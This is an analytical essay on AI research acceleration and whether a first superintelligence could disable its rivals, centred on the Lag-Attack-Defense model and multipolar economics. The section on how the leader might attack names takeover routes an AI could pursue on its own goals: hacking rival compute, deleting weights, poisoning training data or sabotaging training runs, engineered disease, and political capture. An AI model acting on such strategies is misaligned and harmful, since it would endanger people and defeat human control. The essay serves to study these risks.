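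The estimated speed-up is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Many of the tasks have clear right answers, which favors current AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make the result harder to check. They also suggest that Anthropic has a lead in ideas, because it holds secrets that would help a follower.

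METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the self-improvement loop.) Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress", which is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. The company told investors in November that it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

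The blogger nostalgebraist offers a skeptical reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, pointing out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI doing research, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training a year later. This explains the timing well and agrees with METR's view that other causes dominated in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's 80% estimate for autumn 2026, but outsiders can't check how METR arrived at that figure.

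OpenAI supplied a different kind of evidence on 22 November, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. In natural logarithms, a yearly fall of 0.156 means the probability a model gives to the correct next token rises by about 17% a year on average, compared with about 2% before.

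This doesn't mean that research became seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. gw argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. That would produce the same sharp bend without any help from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the bend is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

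The loss also misses reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief scientist points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Broader indexes of ability, including ECI, stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss broke from its own. METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Whatever the explanation, the loss is weak evidence about p until the change shows up in what the models can do.

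AI has probably sped up individual researchers more than whole laboratories. Anthropic reports that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Discussing this figure in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make each researcher more than twice as productive. But researchers who write code faster still have to wait for experiments, so a company's progress can speed up by less.

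Public research gave a more modest picture earlier in the year. The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, with little contribution from AI agents, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. METR estimated that each 1% gain had taken people about 16 hours of work. p depends on whether later gains take more work than earlier ones, which this average doesn't show. These results also predate the strongest models of late 2026.

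### Which values of p and k fit the evidence

The acceleration at Anthropic could have come from a one-time increase in k without changing p, as with a new training method, or better AI could keep making research faster, which would mean p is above 1. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports a single jump in k for the period it covers. It compared straight trend lines with curves that steepen towards infinity and found that two straight lines fit best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. If each point on an index multiplies ability by a constant factor, straight lines mean that p is about 1. An index built from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools showed no acceleration.

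A rough calculation shows what p would be if AI caused the entire speed-up at Anthropic. Take task length as the measure of ability, and suppose that it doubled every 5.5 months before the speed-up, as in Mozilla's trend for closed models. Ability then rises about 4.5-fold in a year. If the rate of growth rises by a factor g over the same year, p is 1 + ln(g)/ln(4.5). METR's estimates give these results:

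| Speed-up over the year | Implied p | Time until growth becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.06 | 9.5 years |
| 1.4 times | 1.2 | 2.1 years |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 9 months |
| 2.9 times | 1.7 | 4 months |

METR's central estimate gives a date close to Cotra's extrapolation, but other estimates that METR considers reasonable give dates years later. The values of p in the table are all below 2, and they are upper limits because p would be closer to 1 if anything besides AI also sped up Anthropic's research. For p to equal 2, the pace would have had to rise 4.5-fold in the year, well above METR's highest figure.

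Values below 1 are harder to rule out than the steady growth of recent years suggests, because developers have sustained that growth by spending much more every year. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold annually. Scaling laws also support this caution, since resources must be multiplied to achieve each equal reduction in loss. If AI had to improve itself on a fixed stock of hardware, progress might slow down. METR found no strong diminishing returns yet, which is encouraging for the leader, but the finding comes from a company whose hardware was still growing.

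The evidence on k is clearer. A four-month lag gives a ratio of about 1.7 at the pace before the speed-up, or about 2.7 if the pace has doubled. A ratio of 16 would require ability to double every month, which is almost three times as fast as the doubled pace and far faster than any pace measured in 2026.

The ratio could rise quickly later if p is about 1.5. For a follower with the same resources and a four-month lag, the model gives a ratio of about 2.3 nine months before growth becomes infinite, 11 two months before and 33 one month before. Training runs of three to four months would interrupt this growth before it got that far, unless developers had found a faster way to improve their models.

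Further measurements in 2027 should help distinguish the explanations. If Anthropic's pace stays at about twice its old rate while its models get much better, the jump was a one-time rise in k, and followers can expect the same jump when they learn the method. If the pace doubles again without a new training method or a surge in hardware, p is probably above 1. Followers could then keep up only by getting the leader's newest models, which the leader would have more reason to withhold.

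## Whether the first superintelligence could stop the others

The first superintelligence could end up as the only one even if its lead never grows, provided a few months is enough time to disable every rival. The United States did not use its four-year lead in atomic bombs to stop the Soviet program. A superintelligence or its owners might choose differently, and might need much less time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the contest between the leader and its rivals as a race between an attack and a defense.

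### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The simplest version of the model has two AIs that both seek power. Whatever the leader wants, it can get it more easily if nobody else is strong enough to interfere, so it attacks as soon as it can. The follower expects this and prepares a defense as soon as it can. Four durations describe the race:

- Takeoff time (TT) is how long an AI needs, from its creation, to start acting freely on its own goals and become able to plan and carry out an attack or a defense.
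- Lag time (LT) is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defense time (DT) is how long it needs after its takeoff to plan and complete a defense.

An AI can finish a takeoff in this sense before it is superintelligent. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers an opponent who has no defense in place, but never works against one who does.

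If the leader's takeoff begins at time zero, the leader can strike at TT + AT. The follower has its defense ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader therefore wins if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so this simplifies to

AT < LT + DT

Suppose the follower is four months behind and needs one month to secure itself. The leader wins if it can attack within five months, and both survive if it needs longer. A follower that can defend as fast as the leader can attack still loses, because it starts later.

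In 2026, the best open models were about four months behind the best public closed models and perhaps seven months behind the best unreleased ones. These lags look bad for open projects, because a project seven months behind a hostile superintelligence would survive only if the attack took more than seven months. A rival company one month behind would have much better chances. If the leader failed to disable that company, the leader might have less time and hardware left to attack open projects, so their survival could depend on a closed rival surviving first.

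### Why takeoff speed might still matter

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that takeoff time has no effect on how many AIs survive, which contradicts Bostrom's view that a faster takeoff makes a single winner more likely. Their algebra is correct, but they assume that both AIs take equally long and that a faster takeoff leaves the other three durations unchanged.

If the takeoff times differ, the leader wins if

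AT < LT + DT + (follower's TT − leader's TT)

A follower with half the hardware might need 12 months for a takeoff that takes the leader six. This gives the leader six extra months to attack, which is more than the typical lag. Theft shortens the leader's window. If the leader completes its takeoff in 12 months and somebody steals the weights that day, the thief starts 12 months late but needs only a month to get the system running. The leader then has 12 + 1 − 12 = 1 month, plus the time the thief needs to build a defense. Recipients of a published superintelligence would also have a very short takeoff.

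Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that a developer might need extra time, or might accept a slightly less capable AI, to make sure that the AI is aligned. If the most careful developer is in the lead, its caution leaves it less time to stop the others.

The other assumption is less plausible. Whatever makes a takeoff faster would probably make attacks and defenses faster too. If an attack takes 12 months, a defense takes three and the lag is four, both AIs survive, because 12 is more than 3 + 4. If AIs did everything ten times as fast, the attack would take 1.2 months and the defense 0.3. The leader would then win easily if the lag were still four months, because 1.2 is less than 0.3 + 4, but both would survive if the lag also shrank to 0.4 months.

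So takeoff speed affects the leader's advantage unless the lag between projects shrinks in proportion to everything else. Part of that lag comes from building data centers, hiring people and raising money, which a faster AI can't speed up tenfold. Leaks and theft may not become ten times as fast either. A faster takeoff therefore probably helps the leader, as Bostrom thought.

Bostrom also gives an example of an accelerating takeoff. An AI needs nine months to get from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower does most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom says this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

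In the simple model, a completed defense works against any attacker, however capable, so the model can't represent this advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter if the odds depended on relative strength. Economists who study conflict often assume that the odds do depend on it. In the simplest of their formulas, a side with x times its opponent's resources wins with probability x/(x + 1). If the growth model's ability ratios are treated as resource ratios, the leader would have a 63% chance of winning at a ratio of 1.7, 73% at 2.7, and 92% at 11.

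### Putting numbers into the model

Nobody can measure attack and defense times for AIs that don't exist, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with guesses. The leader is sure to win if the attack takes less time than the defense, or less time than the lag. It is therefore often enough to rank the three durations. Their example is somebody who expects a lag of months, attacks and defenses that take days, and defenses that take about half as long as attacks:

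| Longest to shortest | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defense | 0.70 | One winner |
| Lag, defense, attack | 0.20 | One winner |
| Defense, attack, lag | 0.01 | One winner |
| Defense, lag, attack | 0.01 | One winner |
| Attack, lag, defense | 0.04 | Either |
| Attack, defense, lag | 0.04 | Either |

The chance of a single winner is at least 0.92. It could be higher, because an attack that takes longer than the lag and longer than the defense can still take less time than the two combined. For example, if the lag is four days, the defense takes three days and the attack takes five, the leader wins.

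The 0.92 figure has become convenient for calculations, but it is only an illustration, and most of it follows directly from the assumptions. Being 90% sure that the lag is the longest of the three already gives the leader a 90% chance.

The model can also take a probability distribution for each duration. If all three are normally distributed and independent, then LT + DT − AT is normally distributed too, and the chance of a single winner is the chance that it is above zero. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two examples, with standard deviations in brackets:

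| Lag | Attack time | Defense time | Mean of LT + DT − AT | Chance of one winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 | About 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 | About 0.003 |

In the lower row the standard deviation of the total is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4, so zero is 2.75 standard deviations above the mean.

Both results are close to certainty because the guesses are so precise. Nobody could know that a superintelligence's attack will take 30 days, give or take three. If the standard deviation of the attack time in the lower row were 15 instead of 3, the chance of a single winner would be about 0.22, more than 70 times as high. With realistic uncertainty about attack times, the probability will rarely be near 0 or 1 unless the lag is extremely long or the attack extremely slow.

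### When attacking is a choice

The simple model assumes that the leader always attacks. In a later version, each AI chooses the option with the best expected result. Let P be the leader's own estimate of the chance that an attack would succeed, either because it would come in time or because the follower hasn't tried to defend itself. The leader attacks if

P × (value of winning) + (1 − P) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking

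Equivalently, the leader attacks only if P/(1 − P) is greater than the loss from failure divided by the gain from victory, both measured against not attacking. If P is 0.5, the leader holds back when the loss would be greater than the gain. If P is 0.92, it holds back only when the loss would be more than 11.5 times the gain. If failure would bring no loss, any chance of success is enough for the leader to attack.

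A failed attacker might lose trade with its victims or suffer retaliation. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that these risks would often deter the leader, because a follower left alone could obstruct it for as long as the follower exists, and might one day overtake and attack it. They suggest making failure worse for the attacker, or building AIs that see only limited value in extra power and so would gain less from victory.

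Their leader is an AI pursuing its own goals. A superintelligence that does what its owners want would attack only on their orders. A company would have to break into competitors' systems, which is a serious crime, and perhaps sabotage the project of a nuclear-armed state. A government would have fewer legal worries and clearer military reasons to attack. If people are in control, the leader may therefore hold back, but a few months of restraint may not be enough if it later gets a better opportunity to attack.

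The follower has a simpler decision. It loses everything if its AI is attacked while undefended, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect followers to build defenses even when they probably won't finish in time. For simplicity, they treat a successful defense as no worse than not being attacked. This assumption is reasonable for a large company but less so for a university or a volunteer project, which might have to use most of its hardware for security.

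The follower could also attack. It succeeds if the lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defense time (LT + AT < DT). With a four-month lag and a two-month attack, it succeeds only if the leader needs more than six months to secure itself. A follower that prepares an attack also has no defense if the leader strikes first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect followers to attack only rarely. They expect the leader to prefer attack to defense because, they argue, a failed attack leaves it in much the same position as a successful defense, facing a hostile rival that it can't remove.

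It is doubtful that attacking its rivals would be the leading superintelligence's best option. A failed attack would give the victim a reason to retaliate and warn everybody else, while quietly improving its own security would provoke nobody. If the leader has nuclear-armed opponents, a failed attack could be far worse than no attack.

All this assumes that each AI knows whether it is ahead. Suppose an AI knows that it and its rival are six months apart but gives itself only a 50% chance of being ahead, and that attacks take two months and defenses one. If it is ahead, its attack succeeds, because the attack is done in two months and its rival's defense in seven. If it is behind, its attack fails, because the attack is done in eight months and its rival's defense in one. Its rival may also have destroyed it before the eight months are up. Compared with an AI that knows it is ahead, its chance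 of success is 50% rather than 100% and it needs a defense more, both of which make it less likely to attack.

The first superintelligence probably could not easily rule out a secret equal, because laboratories keep new models to themselves at first. It would know more about open projects, since anyone can download and test what they publish. It might therefore be more likely to target an open project than an equally capable secret one.

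### Many rivals, and copies of one model

To be the only superintelligence, the leader has to defeat every rival. Each rival adds another condition of the form AT < LT + DT, and the leader has to divide its resources among the attacks. With more rivals, each AI also faces more potential attackers, so it has a stronger reason to defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a single winner is less likely when there are more AIs.

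If the attacks are independent, the leader's chance of defeating every rival falls sharply as the number of rivals grows. With a 0.92 chance against each, it defeats all five rivals with probability 0.92^5, or about 0.66, and all twenty with probability 0.92^20, or about 0.19. Against a thousand it would have practically no chance. On these figures, publishing a superintelligence looks like an excellent way to prevent a single winner.

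But the 0.92 mostly reflects ignorance about how long attacks, defenses and lags will last, and the same facts apply to every rival. If a superintelligence's attack takes three days against one rival, it will probably take about three days against each of the twenty. In the extreme case where all the rivals survive or fall together, the chance of defeating all twenty is still 0.92. If there is a 50% chance of that case and a 50% chance that the attacks are independent, the chance of defeating all twenty is about 0.55.

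Copies of one released model are especially likely to share weaknesses. They have the same weights, so an input that makes one copy malfunction will often work on the others. Many also run on the same kinds of chips and software. The leader can download the model and practice on it privately until it has a reliable attack, but the people running the copies can't do the same with the leader's secret system. Publishing a model therefore helps followers catch up sooner, but also reduces the time the leader needs to attack them.

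Sharing a design also helps with defense. If one group finds a weakness and publishes a fix, thousands of others can install it within hours, so how quickly the groups can defend themselves depends on the fastest group rather than the average one. This only helps groups that install the fix, and only if somebody finds the weakness before the leader uses it. Groups can also make their copies less alike by retraining them, changing the software around them or disconnecting some of them from the internet. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein agree that one AI would have more trouble disabling the others if they were more varied, but warn that a single method of alignment might not work on all of them.

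A hundred thousand copies of one model would be much easier for the first superintelligence to defeat than a hundred thousand independent rivals. Even a dozen different systems on separate hardware might well be harder to defeat than the copies.

### Offense and defense

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. The phrase has several meanings, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists some of them: how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do, how vulnerable each side is to coercion, and how much effort security takes. According to the paper, asking which side the balance favors overall is probably not very useful. The question is narrower in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, because only the difference between attack time and defense time matters.

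Attackers have traditionally had the easier job in computer security. The think-tank report *Tipping the Scales* (CNAS, 2025) explains that a defender must secure a huge number of possible entry points, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a similar argument to suggest that defenses will probably take longer than attacks. If each side can find only one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if both happen to find the same one.

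The balance between offense and defense can change as both sides invest more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and attacks on software with undiscovered flaws. In both cases, further investment by both sides favors the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

A small calculation shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability x. The attacker can use the flaws that it has found and the defender hasn't, and the expected number of these is 100 × x × (1 − x):

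| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | About 1 |

At first, more searching mainly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Past the halfway point, the defender is running out of flaws to fix. Superintelligences could search extremely hard, so one might expect them to be at the bottom of the table, where defense is strong.

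However, the table assumes that both sides search equally well, which is not true during a lag. If the leader finds 99% of the flaws and the follower only 90%, the leader can choose from about ten that the follower missed. The shift towards defense helps followers that have nearly caught up or that start fixing flaws early. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend that human engineers give an AI this head start by fixing weaknesses in its systems before its takeoff, perhaps with automatic tools.

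Defenders can also put several barriers in an attacker's way. If an attack has to get past three independent barriers and has a 10% chance at each, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. An AI that makes a thousand different attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. With three more such barriers, that chance falls to about 0.1%. Adding a few barriers can therefore offset a thousandfold increase in attempts, which suggests that speed alone won't let a leader break into well-protected systems. A superintelligence might still get through by finding one weakness that defeats all six barriers, such as an employee with access to everything.

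*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much an extra unit of AI helps the attacker with how much it helps the defender, and gives a reason to expect the balance to shift toward attackers. A defender can start with an advantage and lose it as it invests more in AI, because attackers can also make the defender's AI less effective, and a defender that relies more on AI gives them more to undermine. This is a serious worry for AIs that guard themselves, since the guard and the target have the same weaknesses.

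Defenders also have to make the investment. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that if only the attacker invests, the attacker gains, whatever happens at higher levels. Leading technology companies do invest, but many other organizations lag far behind. In the open version of a multipolar takeoff, a typical follower might be a university department or a small company that recently downloaded a powerful model. Its AI could do much of the security work if the owner told it to and gave it the hardware.

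Computer security is also only part of the contest. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the balance between offense and defense varies greatly between technologies, with missiles probably favoring offense. The paper adds that a very capable AI might not be able to find a cure for a toxin designed by a somewhat weaker one. Such technologies can protect a follower as well as threaten it, because a follower that can't block an attack might still deter one if it can do terrible damage in return. The model leaves this out because its defeated AIs can't retaliate.

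### How the leader might attack, and how long it would take

The quickest way to stop a rival is probably to hack the computers where it trains its AI. The leader could delete the weights and shut down the hardware. It could also introduce small errors that make the rival's training go wrong for months without anyone finding out why. Planting false research results or poisoned training data would have a similar effect. A lead of a few months could plausibly be long enough for such an attack.

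Killing or disabling the people who run rival projects, for instance with an engineered disease, might take weeks or months to prepare. The leader would have to prepare in secret, while the defenders could work openly on treatments with AIs almost as capable as the attacker's.

A leader probably couldn't stop its rivals quickly enough by outspending them. It could in principle earn enough to hire away their staff and outbid them for all their chips. But several competitors would be selling nearly the same product, and the most valuable rivals already have budgets of tens of billions of dollars. Buying up computing power would also raise its price. Outspending rivals might work with a lead of several years, but is very unlikely to work with a lead of four months.

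Political influence has a similar problem, since elections come years apart and building a following takes time. The first superintelligence could save time by persuading a government already in power. The US government required export licenses for Fable 5 within weeks of its release, so officials can act quickly if an AI alarms them. Shutting down rivals abroad would be much harder, and a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to ban the rivals might also take control of the first one.

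Once a model has been published, the leader can't find and delete every copy by breaking into computers, because the weights fit on an ordinary disk and thousands of people may have copies stored offline. But a stored copy has no power until somebody runs it on a large amount of hardware, so the leader could concentrate on the few hundred or few thousand sites with enough chips to do that.

Even so, the result would not be permanent, and the model's definition of an attack requires permanence. Anyone with a surviving copy could start again on new hardware. To stay alone, the leader would have to keep watching the world's chip factories and data centers, which requires something close to a world government. Publication thus makes it harder to eliminate every rival, but does less to protect any particular one.

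Scarce hardware would slow everyone's attacks and defenses, which can favor the follower. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defense takes 50, and the follower starts 51 days after the leader. The follower's defense is ready on day 101, one day too late. If scarcity makes both the attack and the defense take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the follower is safe on day 126. But if only the follower is short of hardware, as open projects usually are, its defense is ready on day 126 while the attack still finishes on day 100, so the leader's margin grows from one day to 26.

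### Published probabilities

Several forecasts put a number on whether one AI will dominate. They define the outcome so differently that their figures can't simply be averaged.

Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, has an open question titled *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023). The forecast was 33% in November 2025, with 59 forecasters. In October 2024 it was 50%, according to an earlier version of the page, with a range from 17% to 74%, so the forecasters disagreed widely.

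According to the criteria quoted by Pfau, who works on alignment at the UK's AISI, the forecasting question resolves yes if the single most powerful AI system accounts for more than half of world economic output within five years of the first transformative AI. Transformative AI here means AI that raises economic growth to 20–30% a year. This test differs a lot from Bostrom's idea of a singleton. When the forecast was at 45%, Pfau took it as consistent with the view that nobody could justifiably rule out a multipolar outcome.

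This rule could give a misleading result if a superintelligence were open. If most of the world's businesses ran copies of one published model, that model might account for more than half of world output, and the question could resolve as yes even though thousands of independent groups controlled the copies. The question could also resolve as no despite a decisive winner, because a leader might disable every rival and still produce less than half of world output five years later.

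A higher figure comes from Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, where *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* stood at 64% after very little trading. The market resolves as yes only if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before a second one exists. If a second one appears before then and the leader destroys it, the market resolves as no, although this would be a single winner in the Lag-Attack-Defense model. Being stronger than any one government is also far from being stronger than all of them together. The market's creator will judge the outcome personally, and traders have little reason to correct a price that may not pay out for decades.

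Estimates from individuals have even less support. *Fragmented Superintelligence (FSI)* (2026), a self-published framework, gives a 55–65% probability that several superintelligences will coexist in sustained strategic competition. As one person's judgment, this deserves about as much weight as one of the 59 forecasts on Metaculus. The estimate doesn't imply a 35–45% chance of a single winner, because several superintelligences might cooperate, or nobody might build one.

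Some definitions count nations instead of AIs. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* calls an outcome unipolar if one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future, even if that nation's government controls five competing superintelligences. People who count a large group of copies with the same goals as one AI will also give higher odds of a single winner than people who count each copy separately.

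Polls on internet forums can be less relevant than they look. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether multipolar worlds would "compete away" more than 90% of the value that would otherwise survive. The question is about how good a multipolar world would be, so someone who thinks such a world almost impossible could still agree strongly. It also doesn't mention dates, so someone who expects ten years of competition followed by a single winner has no good way to answer it.

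Two narrower forecasts address whether the leader would have the means to stop others. *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?*, a Metaculus question by will_aldred (2024), stood at 6%, with 59 forecasters. A related question by will_aldred, on whether nuclear deterrence would no longer hold five years after AGI, stood at 30%. If both forecasts are about right, a company with the first superintelligence probably couldn't force a nuclear-armed state to give up its own project, and would have to rely on sabotage that the state didn't notice or couldn't trace. The 6% would be less reassuring if a government took over the leading project, because the leader would then have an army from the start.

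## What a long competition between superintelligences would involve

If no superintelligence can disable the others, how much each one can do depends on its share of a few resources. The most important is computing power, which determines how many copies of a system can run and how fast they think. Customers and investors supply the money for computing power and the electricity to run it. Political backing brings permits for data centers and power stations, and sometimes the protection of an army. Each system also has to use part of its hardware to defend itself against its rivals.

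Bostrom describes two forms this competition could take. In the first, AIs compete for customers and investors by offering them good deals, much as companies do. This requires a state strong enough to enforce the law against the AIs. In the second, no state is that strong, and he suggests a comparison with 17th-century Europe, in which the AIs are like the large states and human populations are like small principalities that hope to be safe by joining the winning side. The economic arguments about a long competition mostly assume the first form, in which contracts and property rights hold.

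### The economics of copying

A human lawyer takes decades to raise and train, but a company could copy a digital one in the time it takes to load a file. Bostrom argues that owners would therefore keep adding digital workers until the next one would earn only enough to cover its costs, including electricity and hardware rent.

Suppose that 1,000 human lawyers check contracts for $100 an hour, and that the price depends on the number of workers, N:

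price = $100 × √(1,000 / N)

A digital lawyer does the same work at a cost of $1 an hour, of which 60 cents is hardware rent and 40 cents is electricity. The first one earns almost $100 an hour, so its owner and everyone else with the software add more. Adding more is profitable until there are about 10 million of them and the price has fallen to $1.

Clients now spend $10 million an hour on contract checking instead of $100,000, and get 10,000 times as much of it. A human lawyer can earn only $1 an hour, unless some clients pay extra for a human. Hardware owners receive $6 million of the $10 million and electricity suppliers receive the other $4 million, so the owners of the digital lawyers make no profit.

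That last result depends on how many independent owners there are. When an owner adds a copy and the price falls, it earns less on all the copies it already runs, so a large owner stops earlier. If each owner chooses how many copies to run and takes the others' numbers as given, the market settles like this:

| Independent owners | Price of an hour | Digital lawyers | Owners' combined profit per hour |
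|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | 2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 2 | $1.33 | 5.6 million | $1.9 million |
| 5 | $1.11 | 8.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Thousands | About $1.00 | About 10 million | Almost nothing |

Publishing the model moves the market from the top of the table to the bottom. Clients pay less, and hardware owners rent out four times as many machines. The developer loses its profit, which is another reason to doubt that a leading developer would publish.

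Scarce hardware would make its owners even richer. If the world had enough hardware for only 1 million digital lawyers, the price would settle at about $3.16. Competition for chips would raise the hardware rent from 60 cents to $2.76, even if everybody could use the model for free.

If digital workers turn out to be able to suffer, a country might want to protect them by limiting how hard owners can work them. Bostrom warns that production would then quickly move to countries with laxer rules, because software crosses borders far more easily than people do. In his example, a rule that raised the cost of a digital lawyer from $1.00 to $1.10 would make it unprofitable against foreign competitors.

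### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson (1994) worked out the copying argument in the most detail, for human minds that run as software. *If Uploads Come First* gives the example of a contract lawyer who is already such a mind and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to lend her the money for a copy, which would start with nothing and have to repay the loan. She agrees if the copy's wages would cover the repayments and a life worth living.

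Most digital lawyers might refuse such an offer. But the few who accept can keep accepting, and each new copy lowers the wage until it reaches the least any of them will work for. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers could be copies of one person.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) extends this to a whole society of emulations, or "ems". Once about 1,000 people have become ems and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly four times the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. Ems would be poor in that they would work most of the time to pay for their own existence, but they wouldn't need to feel hunger or pain. Short-lived copies would do most of the work, starting in the morning and stopping or retiring at the end of the day. This would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever the copies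 learned would be lost.

Hanson's scenario requires emulation to be cheap and to arrive while other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human ability. It also requires competitive, lightly regulated markets. In a passage from the book reprinted by Econlib, Hanson adds that enough ems must be willing to copy themselves, and that they must not have organized to avoid competing with each other. Governments could prevent the fall in wages by limiting copying everywhere, but Hanson thinks this would need strong global surveillance, which is hard to manage.

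According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on multipolar scenarios, he assumes only that cheap substitutes for human workers are introduced rapidly, with little regulation and strong protection of property. The substitutes can be emulated human brains (ems) or any other AI.

Hanson's picture of em society is of little use for superintelligences that companies build from scratch, since they would have no human habits to inherit. Their willingness to work is also less of an obstacle, because a developer can train a model to accept any task. The assumption about competition is doubtful because a handful of owners could keep prices well above cost, as the table shows, though thousands of groups with the same open model probably couldn't.

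### Who receives the income

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts the same idea into a standard growth model. In simplified notation, the economy grows at the rate

(a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the yearly improvement in general technology, h is the growth of the human population and c is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights α, β and γ measure how much output depends on labor, ordinary capital and computers. Hanson sets a at 1%, h at 1.5% and c at about 35%, so computer prices halve every two years. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years.

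When machines can do every human job, the weight on labor shifts to computers, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27. Growth jumps to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months. Wages follow the price of computers and halve every two years. People can still get richer if they keep a constant fraction of the capital. If they insist on humans providing some services, so that α stays at 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it.

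*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a milder conclusion about wages. In its model, AI takes over all "bottleneck" work, meaning work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as energy production. People may keep some work that isn't essential for growth. Their pay can't rise above the cost of the computation that would replace them, but it doesn't fall to zero, and on average it is higher than before. Nearly all the growth goes to the owners of computing power, so labor's share of income shrinks towards zero.

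The two models disagree about wages because they make different assumptions about what growth needs besides computers. In Restrepo's economy, computation can eventually do everything that growth requires, so each additional unit adds as much output as the one before. Hanson's economy also needs factories and roads, so extra computers add less and less output when the supply of everything else doesn't keep up. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a reason to side with Hanson, at least for the early years. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge undertaking.

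Economists often object that comparative advantage protects workers, since people should do whatever they are least bad at even if AI is better at everything. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, expects smart machines always to complement some people, who will grow rich and employ others as therapists, coaches and servants. *What about the horses* adds that people, unlike the horses that engines replaced, can use new technology and own AIs. Restrepo answers that if AIs did one part of the essential work and people did the rest, the AIs' part would keep growing while the people's part stayed fixed, so the economy could stay balanced only if AIs did both. *Wages under superintelligence* describes a worse possibility, in which AIs use capital so much more productively that human workers can't afford to rent any and earn only what they can produce with their bare hands.

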